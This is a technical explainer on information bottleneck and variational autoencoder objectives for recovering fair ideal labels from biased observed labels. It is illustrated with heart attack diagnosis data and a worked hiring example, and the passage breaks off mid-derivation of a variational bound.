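# Information bottleneck objectives for learning fair labels from biased ones

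## Biased labels, ideal labels and mutual information

Supervised machine learning fits a model to labelled examples, like job applicants marked hired or rejected. Often the label stands in for something nobody recorded, such as whether the applicant could have done the job. Label bias means that the recorded labels are wrong at different rates for different groups of people. A model that fits these labels closely reproduces their errors. Testing it on held-out labels from the same source cannot reveal this, because those labels contain the same errors.

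One line of research treats the correct label as a hidden variable and tries to infer it during training. *De-Biased Representation Learning for Fairness with Unreliable Labels* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) does this with tools from information theory, mainly the information bottleneck. The same team's *Fair Representation Learning with Unreliable Labels* (2023) changes what the objective compresses. Both papers distinguish the observed label ỹ, which is in the data, from the ideal label y*, which an unbiased process would have recorded and which is unavailable during training. The learned label ŷ is the model's estimate of y*. The sensitive attribute a is group membership, such as race or gender.

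### Missed heart attacks

Heart attack diagnoses in women are an unusually clear example of biased labels, because a study at one hospital measured the errors. Doctors diagnose a heart attack partly from troponin, a protein that injured heart muscle releases into the blood. *High sensitivity cardiac troponin and the under-diagnosis of myocardial infarction in women* (Shah, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) followed 1,126 consecutive patients with suspected acute coronary syndrome at the Royal Infirmary of Edinburgh in 2012. The hospital's standard test used a threshold of 50 nanograms per litre for everybody. Two cardiologists judged each case using that test, then again using a more sensitive test with thresholds of 34 for men and 16 for women, because the upper limit of normal in healthy men is about twice that in healthy women. By the second judgement, 111 women and 131 men had had a heart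 attack of the main type. The standard test had missed 56 of those women and 14 of those men, and it gave no false positives in either sex.

The flip rate, ρ, is the probability that the recorded label is the opposite of the ideal label. For true heart attacks in Edinburgh, ρ was 50% in women and 11% in men; for patients without one, it was zero. These figures treat the cardiologists' second judgement as the ideal label, which is an approximation. Mills, Newby and colleagues (2026), in *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)*, an international consensus statement, concede that no gold standard for the diagnosis exists independently of troponin. The best evidence that the second judgement was closer to the truth is the patients' outcomes. Within a year, 25% of the women whose heart attacks the standard test missed had died or had another heart attack, compared with 24%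 of the women whose heart attacks it caught and 4% of the women who had none. The 2026 definition uses sex-specific thresholds to avoid under-recognising heart attacks in women.

Deleting the sex column from those records would leave all 56 wrong entries in place and remove information required for a correct rule. When the cardiologists used the sensitive test with the same threshold of 26 for both sexes, they counted 80 heart attacks among the women rather than 111, and 142 among the men rather than 131.

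The Edinburgh figures also show how easily label bias can be mistaken for a difference in base rates, a real difference between groups in how common something is. The standard test identified heart attacks in 11% of the women and 19% of the men, and the second judgement in 22% and 21%. *Gender disparities in delayed angina diagnosis* (Mostafa, Sayed and colleagues, 2025) faces the same ambiguity in US survey data, where women with symptoms of angina had 2.61 times men's odds of never having received a diagnosis. Fewer of those women may have had heart disease, in which case their doctors were right not to diagnose it. Against this explanation, the paper reports an odds ratio of 3.02 among participants who later died of cardiac causes, though the interval is wide (1.18 to 7.75).

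In hiring, researchers can design experiments that rule out base rates as an explanation for unequal outcomes. In *Systemic Discrimination among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2021) sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications with randomised characteristics to 108 companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points, which differences in qualifications cannot explain. Michigan Public (2024) put the relative gap at about 9% for a typical employer, compared with 50% in a well-known study from twenty years earlier.

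### A running example

This invented hiring record uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple, and its errors are far larger than those the callback experiments found. It covers 1,000 applicants in two groups of equal size, with half of each group truly qualified. In the disadvantaged group (a = 1), the record lists 40% of the qualified people as unqualified. In the privileged group (a = 0), it lists 40% of the unqualified people as qualified, and all other labels in the record are correct.

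| Group | Truly qualified | Truly unqualified | Listed as qualified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disadvantaged | 250, of whom 150 listed as qualified | 250, none listed as qualified | 150 of 500 (30%) |
| Privileged | 250, all listed as qualified | 250, of whom 100 listed as qualified | 350 of 500 (70%) |

This is the error pattern that Zhang and colleagues (2022) assume, with one flip rate for each group. A more general definition comes from Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi, in *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias*. They give each group g a transition matrix, a table with the entries

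Tᵍ(i, j) = P(ỹ = j | y* = i, a = g),

and call the labels biased if any group's matrix differs from the matrix for the whole population. If all the matrices agree, the errors are ordinary label noise. In the running example they disagree, since a qualified person has a 60% chance of a correct record in one group and 100% in the other. Pooled over both groups, though, each kind of label flips 20% of the time. Someone who looked only at the pooled matrix would think a careless clerk had flipped every fifth label at random.

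Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, summarise earlier work as finding that models are robust to random noise but sensitive to label bias, even at modest levels. The running example suggests why. Let p be the probability, given everything in an application, that the applicant is truly qualified. A model trained on the record accepts an applicant when its predicted chance of ỹ = 1 exceeds one half. Under random 20% flips, that chance is 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), or 0.2 + 0.6p, which exceeds one half exactly when p does, so the model makes the same decisions as it would with clean labels. Under the biased record, if the model knows the group, the chance is 0.6p for a disadvantaged applicant and 0.4 + 0.6p for a privileged one, so the disadvantaged applicant needs p above about 83% to be accepted, while the privileged one needs p above about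 17%.

Hiding the group from the model fixes this only in the special case where the two errors mirror each other, as they do here, and nothing in an application hints at group membership. The errors would then average out to 0.2 + 0.6p, and the cut-off would return to one half. If the record were biased against the disadvantaged group but accurate for the other, the same model would apply a cut-off of 62.5% to everyone.

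Applications also usually contain clues to group membership. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measured how well a dataset's other columns predict the sensitive one, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.93 for gender in Adult, a census dataset used to predict incomes above $50,000. They then relabelled 20% of the high-earning women in the training data as low earners and left the test data unchanged. The model found a larger share of the high-earning men than of the high-earning women, and the relabelling widened this gap from 0.08 to 0.21. Relabelling 80% widened it to 0.52. In Compas, a dataset on reoffending whose other columns predict race less well (0.69), the same 20% relabelling moved the gap from 0.17 to 0.21, which was not statistically significant.

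Removing inputs addresses faults in the inputs. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) uses causal diagrams to distinguish label bias from measurement bias. Under label bias, the features are sound but the label is a distorted version of the fair one, while under measurement bias the features are distorted.

Two standard measures describe how unequally a model treats groups. The demographic parity gap compares how often each group gets a positive prediction:

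ΔDP = |P(ŷ = 1 | a = 1) − P(ŷ = 1 | a = 0)|.

The equal opportunity gap makes the same comparison among people whose true label is positive:

|P(ŷ = 1 | y* = 1, a = 1) − P(ŷ = 1 | y* = 1, a = 0)|.

ΔDP can be computed without labels, but the equal opportunity gap requires them, so under label bias its value depends on which labels are used. In the running example, a model that copied ỹ would have a ΔDP of 0.4. Measured against y*, its equal opportunity gap would also be 0.4, because it would find all the qualified privileged applicants but only 60% of the qualified disadvantaged ones. An auditor who had only ỹ would report perfect accuracy and a gap of zero for this model. The same auditor would report 80% accuracy for a model that returned y* exactly, with a gap of 0.29 against the privileged group.

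A ΔDP of zero is the right target here only because half of each group is qualified. If instead 30% of one group and 70% of the other were qualified and the record contained no errors, the last column of the table would be identical, and copying ỹ would be correct. Group membership and observed labels alone cannot distinguish these cases, so choosing between them requires a further assumption.

### Measuring shared information

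Information theory puts a number on how much one label reveals about another. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits:

H(A) = −Σ P(A) log₂ P(A).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. So does ỹ in the running example, since the record lists 500 of the 1,000 applicants as qualified. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B),

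where H(A|B) is the average entropy of A that remains once B is known. It is zero exactly when A and B are independent. Conditional mutual information is the same reduction for someone who already knows a third variable:

I(A;B|C) = H(A|C) − H(A|B,C).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution p lies from another, q:

KL[p ‖ q] = Σ p log₂(p/q).

The KL divergence between two distributions is never negative, and it is zero only if they are the same. The mutual information between A and B is the KL divergence between their joint distribution and the distribution they would have if they were independent.

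The data processing inequality states that processing cannot add information. If C depends on A only through B, then

I(A;C) ≤ I(A;B).

In the running example, ỹ splits 30–70 in one group and 70–30 in the other, so its entropy given the group is 0.88 bits and I(a;ỹ) = 1 − 0.88 = 0.12 bits. Given the ideal label, ỹ has an 80–20 split with an entropy of 0.72 bits, so I(y*;ỹ) = 0.28 bits. Given both, ỹ is certain for half the applicants and has a 60–40 split for the other half, with an entropy of 0.97 bits. The average entropy is 0.49 bits, so I(y*,a;ỹ) = 0.51 bits.

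That joint figure is larger than the sum of 0.28 and 0.12 because what a label implies depends on group membership. A recorded label of "qualified" is always correct for a disadvantaged applicant but has a 29% chance of being wrong for a privileged one. The remaining 0.49 bits of ỹ are random, since neither y* nor a determines which qualified disadvantaged applicants are mislabeled.

### The original information bottleneck

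Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, asked what it means for a signal to contain relevant information. Their answer was to name a second variable that the signal should help predict, and then look for the shortest code for the signal that still predicts it. With x for the input, t for the code and y for the target, the problem is to choose the encoding that minimises

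I(x;t) − μ I(t;y).

The term I(x;t) penalizes all the information the code retains about the input, and I(t;y) rewards the part that is relevant to the target. The weight μ sets the trade-off between them. Most texts call this weight β, but the 2022 and 2023 papers use β for a different weight. A small μ yields a code that retains almost nothing, and a large μ yields one that retains every predictive detail. The review *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) points out that I(t;y) cannot exceed I(x;y). This follows from the data processing inequality, because the code gets information about the target only through the input.

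The information bottleneck takes its target as given, which is a problem when the target is the biased observed label ỹ. In the running example, a code that carries only true qualification captures 0.28 bits of information about ỹ, while a code that also carries group membership captures 0.51 bits. Group membership therefore counts as relevant information under the bottleneck objective, and the best code includes it when μ is large enough.

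Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2020), in *A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness*, changed the credit term to conditional mutual information, I(t;y|a), which counts only the information a code gives about the task label beyond what group membership already gives. In the running example, a code for qualification would score 0.40 bits, and adding group membership to it would increase the compression penalty without raising that score. They designed this objective for task labels taken at face value, and it does not separately estimate the ideal label.

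### Codes from a variational autoencoder

To use any of this on real data, a model has to produce the code. Both of the papers by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues use a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks with a compressed representation between them. The encoder q(z|x) turns each input into a small probability distribution, typically a Gaussian with its own mean and variance, and draws the code z from it. The decoder p(x|z) tries to rebuild the input from the code. The prior p(z) is a fixed reference distribution, usually a standard Gaussian, and training penalises the encoder for straying from it. The quantity to maximise is

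E[log p(x|z)] − KL[q(z|x) ‖ p(z)],

with the average E taken over codes that the encoder draws. The log-probability rewards faithful reconstruction, and the KL penalty limits how much about each input the code can hold.

For fairness, both papers split the code into two parts. The fair code z should carry no information about the sensitive attribute a. The sensitive code s should contain all the information about a, which a second decoder checks by recovering a from s.

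Such a split is not enough to keep the representation fair once ỹ is used in training. Zhang and colleagues (2022) warn that sensitive information leaking in through unreliable labels contaminates the fair representation again. In the running example, a fair code that already carries y* has an incentive to readmit a because doing so would add up to 0.24 bits of information about ỹ.

Zhang and colleagues (2023) go further and conclude from their experiments that the output stays biased no matter how fair z is, as long as z has to predict ỹ. This cannot be literally true. By the data processing inequality, a label computed from z alone can contain no more information about a than z does, so if z contained none, ΔDP would be zero. More likely, trained codes are only approximately independent of group membership, and fitting ỹ amplifies the remaining dependence.

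The learned label ŷ should not simply copy the biased label ỹ, but it should still share some information with it, so the aim cannot be to minimise I(ŷ;ỹ). A copy of ỹ would share the full 1 bit. A label independent of ỹ, such as a coin toss, would reach the minimum of zero and be perfectly fair as measured by ΔDP, but it would be correct for about half the applicants. The ideal label y* shares 0.28 bits with ỹ, because ỹ is correct for 80% of people and any good estimate of y* has to agree with it for most of them.

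Aiming for an I(ŷ;ỹ) of 0.28 bits would not help either. Flipping a random fifth of the observed labels would also produce a label that shares 0.28 bits with ỹ, but it would agree with the ideal label only 68% of the time and still have a ΔDP of 0.24. An objective has to keep the part of ỹ that comes from y* and drop the part that comes from a, and the size of I(ŷ;ỹ) does not show which part was kept.

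## The two objectives, term by term

To keep the part of ỹ that comes from y* and drop the part that comes from a, a model needs somewhere to represent the dropped part. Both papers by Zhang and colleagues use the sensitive code s for this. Their models compute the learned label ŷ from the fair code z alone, and their objectives reward both ŷ and s for predicting ỹ. The sensitive code is meant to account for the bias, and ŷ for the rest.

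### From the input to the learned label

The input x is a person's record without the sensitive attribute. An encoder turns x into the two codes, z and s. One decoder rebuilds x from both codes together, and another has to recover a from s. In the 2022 paper, this part of the training maximises

E[log p(x|z,s) + η log p(a|s)] − KL[q(z,s|x) ‖ p(z,s)] − κ I(z;s).

The weight η sets the reward for recovering the sensitive attribute, and κ sets the penalty on information shared between z and s. A separate discriminator network estimates this shared information. The 2023 paper uses the same expression with η fixed at 1.

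Zhang and colleagues (2023) deliberately withhold a from the encoder so that s captures the traces of group membership in x. As a result, s can contain no more information about the group than x does. Ceccon and colleagues measured predictability scores of 0.93 for gender in Adult and 0.69 for race in Compas, which suggests that s can capture much less about the group in Compas.

Another network computes ŷ from z. In the 2022 paper, it outputs a single number, which a logistic function converts into a probability that the ideal label is positive. In the 2023 paper, it outputs a probability for each class, and ŷ is a class drawn from that distribution. With two classes, the 2023 version of ŷ can hold at most one bit of information, while the 2022 number can hold more.

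The last two decoders predict ỹ, one from ŷ and the other from s. They are used only during training. For a new applicant, the model computes z and then ŷ, without using s.

Both papers also propose using z as an input to other classifiers. These classifiers must again be trained on ỹ, and Zhang and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that this reintroduces discrimination.

### Earlier autoencoders that trust the labels

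Most of this layout predates the two papers. In *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015) passed the sensitive attribute straight to the decoder, so that z did not need to encode it, and penalised any remaining difference between the groups' distributions of z. They warned that when group and label are correlated, doing this without labels can produce a code that is random or degenerate with respect to the label. They therefore included the label in the training objective, rewarding codes that predict it.

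Their model, usually called VFAE, can also train on unlabeled examples by estimating the missing labels. But it treats every recorded label as correct, so if those labels are biased, the remedy reintroduces group information. Zhang and colleagues in effect treat every ideal label as missing and use ỹ only as evidence about it.

The split into two codes comes from *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement* (Creager, Madras and colleagues, 2019). Its model, FFVAE, has the same decoders, the same reward for recovering a and the same kind of independence penalty. It gives each sensitive attribute its own dimension of s, so that a user can later delete any combination, such as race and gender. Zhang and colleagues drop the one-dimension-per-attribute requirement because they never edit s. FFVAE's encoder is trained without task labels. They are used only later, to train a classifier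 on the finished code, and the method does not check them for bias.

In both papers, Zhang and colleagues say that, as far as they know, theirs is the first fair representation method that tries to recover the ideal labels, which is true only in a narrow sense. Choi, Dang and Van den Broeck (2020) had already inferred a hidden fair label from biased ones in *Group Fairness by Probabilistic Modeling with Latent Fair Decisions*, though with a different kind of probabilistic model and no learned codes. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022), which appeared about three months before the first of the two papers, also treats the observed label as a biased proxy. It learns a code that is independent of the group and keeps the information in the ideal label. Its theory assumes that the features and the observed label together are a one-to-one function of the ideal label, the group and noise, and that these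 three are independent of one another. The two papers by Zhang and colleagues add an explicit ŷ, shaped by information bottleneck terms.

### The 2022 objective

Zhang and colleagues (2022) add to the autoencoder an information bottleneck loss, which training minimises:

λI(x;z,s) + I(s;ŷ) − βI(s;ỹ) − ξI(ŷ;ỹ).

This is a loss, so terms with a plus sign are penalized and terms with a minus sign are rewarded. The weights λ, β and ξ lie between 0 and 1.

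The compression term, λI(x;z,s), penalises everything the two codes retain about the input, so that they do not simply copy x.

The term I(s;ŷ) penalises a learned label that shares information with the sensitive code. It is the only term in either bottleneck objective that acts directly on the link between ŷ and the group. It also drops out in the derivation of the loss that Zhang and colleagues actually trained. The independence penalty partly makes up for the loss. Since ŷ depends on s only through z, the data processing inequality gives

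I(s;ŷ) ≤ I(s;z),

and pushing I(s;z) towards zero pushes I(s;ŷ) towards zero as well.

The term βI(s;ỹ) has a minus sign in the objective, so it rewards the sensitive code s for predicting the observed label ỹ. The design needs this because s is supposed to absorb the bias in ỹ. The 2022 paper confusingly describes β as a way to penalise the influence of s.

*CAD-VAE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) assumes its labels are correct and does the opposite, trying to remove label information from the sensitive code. It trains a classifier to predict the label from that code, then adjusts the encoder to make the classifier as uncertain as possible. Whatever the label and the group have in common goes into another code, which is also used to predict the label. If the labels were biased, their group-linked errors would be part of what the label and the group have in common, so they would reach the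 prediction through this second code.

The term ξI(ŷ;ỹ) rewards the learned label ŷ for predicting the observed label ỹ. Without this term or a similar one, ŷ would have no connection to the task.

### Examples that count for less

The 2022 paper also trains a second classifier, f, to predict ỹ from z. The loss for each example is

(1 − p(ỹ|s)) · ℓ(f(z), ỹ),

where ℓ is the cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving a low probability to the recorded label. The factor in front is the example's weight. The more confidently the sensitive code predicts an example's observed label, the less that example counts. Zhang and colleagues (2022) reason that a label one can guess from sensitive information is more likely to be discriminatory.

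The running example shows how this can help. Suppose s holds only group membership. The record lists 30% of the disadvantaged group and 70% of the privileged group as qualified. A disadvantaged applicant listed as unqualified therefore has a weight of 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and one listed as qualified has a weight of 0.7. These weights are reversed in the privileged group.

| Group and observed label | Applicants | Wrong labels among them | Weight of each |
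| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disadvantaged, unqualified | 350 | 100 | 0.3 |
| Disadvantaged, qualified | 150 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Privileged, qualified | 350 | 100 | 0.3 |
| Privileged, unqualified | 150 | 0 | 0.7 |

All 200 wrong labels get the low weight. So do 500 correct ones, but wrong labels still fall from 20% of the examples to 14% of the total weight.

The effect on decisions is larger than that change suggests. When the record is biased against the disadvantaged group but accurate for the other, the weights bring the cut-off for a model that cannot see the group from 62.5% back to exactly 50%. That exact correction depends on half of each group being qualified. Whether the weight is justified in general depends on when anyone can infer an ideal label at all.

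The classifier f is separate from the network that computes ŷ. The weighted loss therefore influences ŷ only by changing z.

### The 2023 objective

Zhang and colleagues (2023) drop the weighted classifier and replace the bottleneck loss with a shorter expression, which training maximises:

I(ŷ;ỹ) + βI(s;ỹ) − γI(ŷ;z).

The two rewards are the same as before, except that the reward for ŷ now has a fixed weight of 1. The new term, γI(ŷ;z), penalises the information that the learned label takes from the fair code. Here ŷ takes the place of the code in the original information bottleneck, since it compresses z and predicts ỹ. According to the paper, the penalty should stop ŷ from memorising z and remove any nuisance information left in z.

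The next table shows which parameters, excluding those of the decoders, receive gradients from each term, meaning that training adjusts them to improve that term. The two codes come from one encoder, so any layers they share receive gradients through both codes.

| Term | Objective | Encoder, through z | Encoder, through s | Network for ŷ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compression, λI(x;z,s) | 2022 | Yes | Yes | No |
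| Separation of ŷ from s, I(s;ŷ) | 2022, but absent from the trained loss | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prediction from s, βI(s;ỹ) | Both | No | Yes | No |
| Prediction from ŷ, I(ŷ;ỹ) | Both, with weight ξ in 2022 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weighted classifier on z | 2022 | Yes | Only through the weight | No |
| Compression of ŷ, γI(ŷ;z) | 2023 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independence, κI(z;s) | Both | Yes | Yes | No |

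### What keeps ŷ from copying ỹ

Both objectives reward agreement between ŷ and ỹ, and neither has a term that penalises it. Any limit on this agreement has to come indirectly, from restricting the information available to ŷ.

The reward βI(s;ỹ) and the decoder that recovers a are both meant to put group information into s. The independence penalty should then keep the same information out of z. Because ŷ depends only on z, it would then have to predict ỹ from qualification rather than group. If κ were zero, training s to explain the bias would affect ŷ only through any layers the two codes share.

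The 2023 paper says that an example is more likely to be a victim of discrimination when the sensitive code predicts its label well, and that the objective discourages ŷ from resembling ỹ for unfair samples. The example weight in the 2022 objective had at least part of this effect. But the 2023 objective has no such weight, and how well s predicts one person's label has no direct effect on that person's ŷ.

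Compression is no substitute. Suppose z has leaked, so that it carries both qualification and group. In the running example, compare two labels that might be learned, the ideal label and a discriminatory one that is positive only for qualified applicants from the privileged group.

| | Ideal label y* | Qualified and privileged only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information shared with ỹ | 0.28 bits | 0.31 bits |
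| Information taken from z | 1 bit | 0.81 bits |
| Information shared with the group | 0 bits | 0.31 bits |
| Accuracy against y* | 100% | 75% |
| ΔDP | 0 | 0.5 |

The discriminatory label shares more information with ỹ because the record lists all 250 of those applicants as qualified. It also contains less information from z, because a label that is positive for only a quarter of people has lower entropy than one that splits them in half. It therefore scores better than the ideal label on both terms, and raising γ widens the gap. The penalty on I(ŷ;z) limits how much information from z ŷ contains, whether that information concerns qualification or the group.

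Only the independence penalty favours the ideal label here. When s encodes the group, a z that supports the discriminatory label must share at least 0.31 bits of information with s. If γ is 0.1, the ideal label scores better than the discriminatory one when κ is above about 0.17.

A large γ causes a different problem. The ideal label gains 0.28 bits from predicting ỹ and loses γ times 1 bit, so once γ passes 0.28, a constant ŷ, which carries no information, scores higher. Zhang and colleagues (2023) set γ to 0.5 in their experiments, which would be too high for this example. Their labels were far from constant, so these idealised scores should not be read as predictions of what their networks learned.

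The term βI(s;ỹ) rewards any information in the sensitive code s that helps predict ỹ, including qualification. If qualification moved from z into s, then s would share 0.51 bits with ỹ instead of 0.12. The codes would still be independent, s would still reveal the group, and the decoder could still rebuild x because it takes both codes as input. But there would be nothing left from which to infer ŷ. With γ at 0.1, the 2023 objective scores this arrangement above the intended one once β exceeds about 0.45, which is within the range of 0.1 to 0.7 that Zhang and colleagues tried.

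The same migration would make the 2022 example weights larger for wrong labels than for correct ones. If s held both group and qualification, it would predict the labels of unqualified disadvantaged applicants and qualified privileged applicants with certainty. Those labels are all correct, but they would get a weight of zero. Among qualified disadvantaged applicants, correct labels would have a probability of 0.6 and so a weight of 0.4, while wrong labels would have a weight of 0.6. The weights work as intended only if s holds group membership and little else, but the reward for predicting ỹ encourages it to hold qualification too.

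### Copying as memorisation

There is another way for a network to copy its labels, which is to memorise them one by one. Here a direct penalty does exist. Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights*, work with I(w;ỹ|x), the information that a network's weights w hold about the training labels beyond what the inputs already reveal. They build on a result that splits the expected cross-entropy into three parts:

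H(ỹ|x) − I(w;ỹ|x) + a KL term for the classifier's remaining error.

Because of the minus sign, ordinary training rewards memorisation. One remedy is to limit the label information in the gradients by using an extra network that predicts those gradients without seeing the labels.

They also prove how much limiting memorisation achieves. If 80% of the handwritten digits in a training set have a random wrong label, a network whose weights hold no memorised information must disagree with at least 80% of the training labels, which is desirable because that many are wrong. If the weights store one bit of such information per example, the guaranteed minimum falls to 40.5%.

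This penalty would not remove label bias, though. In the running example, if x reveals both qualification and group, only the 0.49 bits of chance in the labels are left to memorise. Limiting I(w;ỹ|x) stops a network from storing those bits. But the group-linked part of ỹ is predictable from x, so a network can learn it as a general rule without memorising individual labels. Neither objective by Zhang and colleagues contains a memorisation penalty, and both train on ỹ with cross-entropy, so they rely on general limits, such as the size of the codes, to prevent the network from copying ỹ.

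### Separate decoders and a joint decoder

Zhang and colleagues (2023) assume that ỹ depends jointly on the sensitive information and the ideal label, but their loss uses two separate decoders. One, p(ỹ|ŷ), predicts the observed label from the learned label, and the other, p(ỹ|s), predicts it from the sensitive code. The 2022 objective also rewards these two predictions separately.

In the running example, suppose ŷ equals y* and s equals a. The decoder that sees only ŷ gives every qualified applicant an 80% chance of a positive record, and the one that sees only s gives every disadvantaged applicant a 30% chance. The true chance for a qualified disadvantaged applicant is 60%, which neither decoder can produce.

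In bits, the two decoders can account for 0.28 and 0.12 of the 0.51 that the pair (y*, a) shares with ỹ. The missing 0.12 bits exist only in the combination. (It is a coincidence that this figure is so close to the information in group membership alone.)

A joint decoder, p(ỹ|ŷ,s), could capture all 0.51 bits. It would also change what earns ŷ a reward. By the chain rule for mutual information,

I(ŷ,s;ỹ) = I(s;ỹ) + I(ŷ;ỹ|s).

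With a joint decoder, the objective rewards ŷ only for what it adds to s in predicting ỹ, which is the conditional reward Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues used for fair codes. With separate decoders, ŷ is rewarded for everything it predicts about ỹ, including what s already explains.

The difference reverses the ranking of the two labels compared above. With separate decoders, and before any other penalty, the discriminatory label scores higher, at 0.31 bits to the ideal label's 0.28. With a joint decoder and s equal to a, the ideal label accounts for 0.51 bits in total and the discriminatory one for 0.32. Both labels add 0.20 bits about privileged applicants' records, but the discriminatory label is always negative for disadvantaged applicants, so it adds nothing about their records once the group is known from s.

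Joint decoders are older than either objective. Kehrenberg, Chen and Quadrianto (2018), in *Tuning Fairness by Marginalizing Latent Target Labels*, have a classifier predict the ideal label and then convert its output into a prediction of the observed one:

P(ỹ = 1|x,a) = P(ỹ = 1|ŷ = 1,a) · P(ŷ = 1|x) + P(ỹ = 1|ŷ = 0,a) · P(ŷ = 0|x).

Training compares this converted prediction with ỹ, and at test time the user keeps only the classifier. With two groups and two classes, the conversion needs four probabilities. In the running example they are 0.6 and 0 for the disadvantaged group, and 1 and 0.4 for the privileged one. If the classifier gives a disadvantaged applicant a probability p of being qualified, the converted probability of a positive record is 0.6p. This already accounts for the bias, so fitting the biased record does not require lowering p.

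Kehrenberg and colleagues choose a target rate of positive decisions and work backwards to these four numbers, keeping as many of the observed labels as possible, rather than learning the numbers from the labels. If both groups should have the same rate, they find the average of the recorded rates safer than the higher or the lower one. In the running example, the average of 30% and 70% is 50%, and their procedure returns the correct four probabilities because half of each group really is qualified and all of the errors within a group go one way. The user has to assume the target rate, and a wrong target would produce wrong probabilities.

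*ProbLog4Fairness* builds the same kind of decoder from logical rules. The observed label is positive if the ideal label is positive and no negative bias occurs, or if the ideal label is negative and a positive bias occurs. The user sets the probability of each kind of bias for each group from domain knowledge, or estimates it from a small set of examples with both biased and unbiased labels. Learning these probabilities along with the classifier is outside the paper's scope, because the loss would then have more than one best solution, some of which may be biased classifiers. For example, if ŷ were the opposite of y* for everybody, a freely learned decoder could swap the classes back and fit ỹ equally well.

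Choi and colleagues also require that the other features, x, provide no further information about the observed label once the ideal label and the group are known. Otherwise, they point out, a model can fit the data perfectly with a hidden label that is unrelated to the features. This makes it risky to attach a joint decoder to the architecture of Zhang and colleagues without other changes. Their s is a code computed from x, so it can carry any feature that helps predict ỹ, and a decoder that reads both ŷ and s could predict ỹ without using ŷ. The methods of Choi and colleagues, Kehrenberg and colleagues and *ProbLog4Fairness* avoid this by giving the decoder the recorded sensitive attribute, which can't carry other features.

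## Variational bounds for the prediction and compression terms

The scores in the running example are exact because the example specifies every probability. A network trained on real records has data from only a sample of people, and its codes are continuous, so I(ŷ;ỹ) and I(ŷ;z) cannot be computed this way. Zhang and colleagues (2023) replace both terms with variational bounds, which are computable quantities that provably lie on one side of the true value. The 2022 loss uses the same kind of bound, although that paper presents its substitutions as equalities.

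### Where the difficulty lies

Let q stand for any distribution that follows from the data and the encoder, and p for a substitute that the model supplies. The two terms are then

I(ŷ;ỹ) = E[log q(ỹ|ŷ) − log q(ỹ)],

I(ŷ;z) = E[log q(ŷ|z) − log q(ŷ)].

Two of these four distributions are easy to get. The share of each label in the record gives q(ỹ), and the network that computes ŷ outputs q(ŷ|z). The other two require an average over every input and every code the encoder could draw for it:

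q(ŷ) = ∫ q(x) q(z|x) q(ŷ|z) dz dx,

q(ỹ|ŷ) = ∫ q(x,ỹ) q(z|x) q(ŷ|z) dz dx / q(ŷ).

Both averages change whenever training adjusts the encoder. Counting the recorded labels is enough to estimate the distribution of ỹ itself, although Zhang and colleagues (2023) say this distribution makes the first term intractable.

One can also estimate mutual information between two discrete variables by counting. In *MIFair*, Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) penalise the information that a classifier's predictions share with sensitive attributes. For each minibatch (the small set of examples used in one training step), they average the model's output probabilities within each group and put the averages into the formula for mutual information. Averaging probabilities instead of counting hard decisions keeps the estimate differentiable. They prefer this method to variational estimators because it needs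 less computation and avoids the underestimation and instability that lower bounds can cause. However, it requires large batches that include every subgroup.

The same method would work for I(ŷ;ỹ) when ŷ is categorical, as in the 2023 paper. It would not work for the real-valued ŷ of the 2022 paper, or for I(s;ỹ), because s is continuous and practically no two people share a value of it. Variational bounds cover all these cases. They are also sums over examples, so a minibatch gives an unbiased estimate of their gradient. Mutual information itself involves the logarithm of an average over everyone, and the logarithm of a small batch's average is a biased estimate of that.

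### A lower bound on prediction

The bound on I(ŷ;ỹ) comes from Barber and Agakov (2003), in *The IM Algorithm*, who wanted to maximise the information that gets through a noisy communication channel. It replaces the unknown q(ỹ|ŷ) with a decoder p(ỹ|ŷ). Adding and subtracting log p(ỹ|ŷ) inside the average gives

I(ŷ;ỹ) = E[log p(ỹ|ŷ)] + H(ỹ) + E[log q(ỹ|ŷ) − log p(ỹ|ŷ)].

The last average is KL[q(ỹ|ŷ) ‖ p(ỹ|ŷ)], averaged over ŷ. Since a KL divergence is never negative, dropping it leaves a lower bound:

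I(ŷ;ỹ) ≥ E[log p(ỹ|ŷ)] + H(ỹ).

The entropy H(ỹ) depends only on the recorded labels, so it does not affect training. The remaining term is the negative cross-entropy, so maximising the bound is the same as training an ordinary classifier to predict ỹ from ŷ.

Suppose ŷ equals y* in the running example. The record then agrees with ŷ 80% of the time, whichever value ŷ takes. A decoder that predicts agreement with 80% confidence makes the bound exact, at 0.28 bits. A decoder with 90% confidence gives 0.21 bits, and one with 99% confidence gives −0.34 bits. The last bound is valid but useless, because mutual information cannot be negative.

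Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that this approach becomes hard when the decoder has to predict something high-dimensional, such as video. Here the decoder predicts a single label. With two classes and a categorical ŷ, it has only two probabilities to learn, so the gap between the bound and the true mutual information should almost vanish in training. The decoder p(ỹ|s) is harder to learn because it is a function of a continuous code. If a gap remains, the bound understates how much s reveals about the recorded label.

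### An upper bound on compression

A penalty needs a bound from the other side. If training subtracted a lower bound on I(ŷ;z), it could improve its score by making that bound looser, without compressing anything. The 2023 paper therefore replaces the unknown overall distribution q(ŷ) with a substitute marginal p(ŷ). The same step as before gives

I(ŷ;z) = E[log q(ŷ|z) − log p(ŷ)] − KL[q(ŷ) ‖ p(ŷ)],

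and dropping the subtracted divergence leaves

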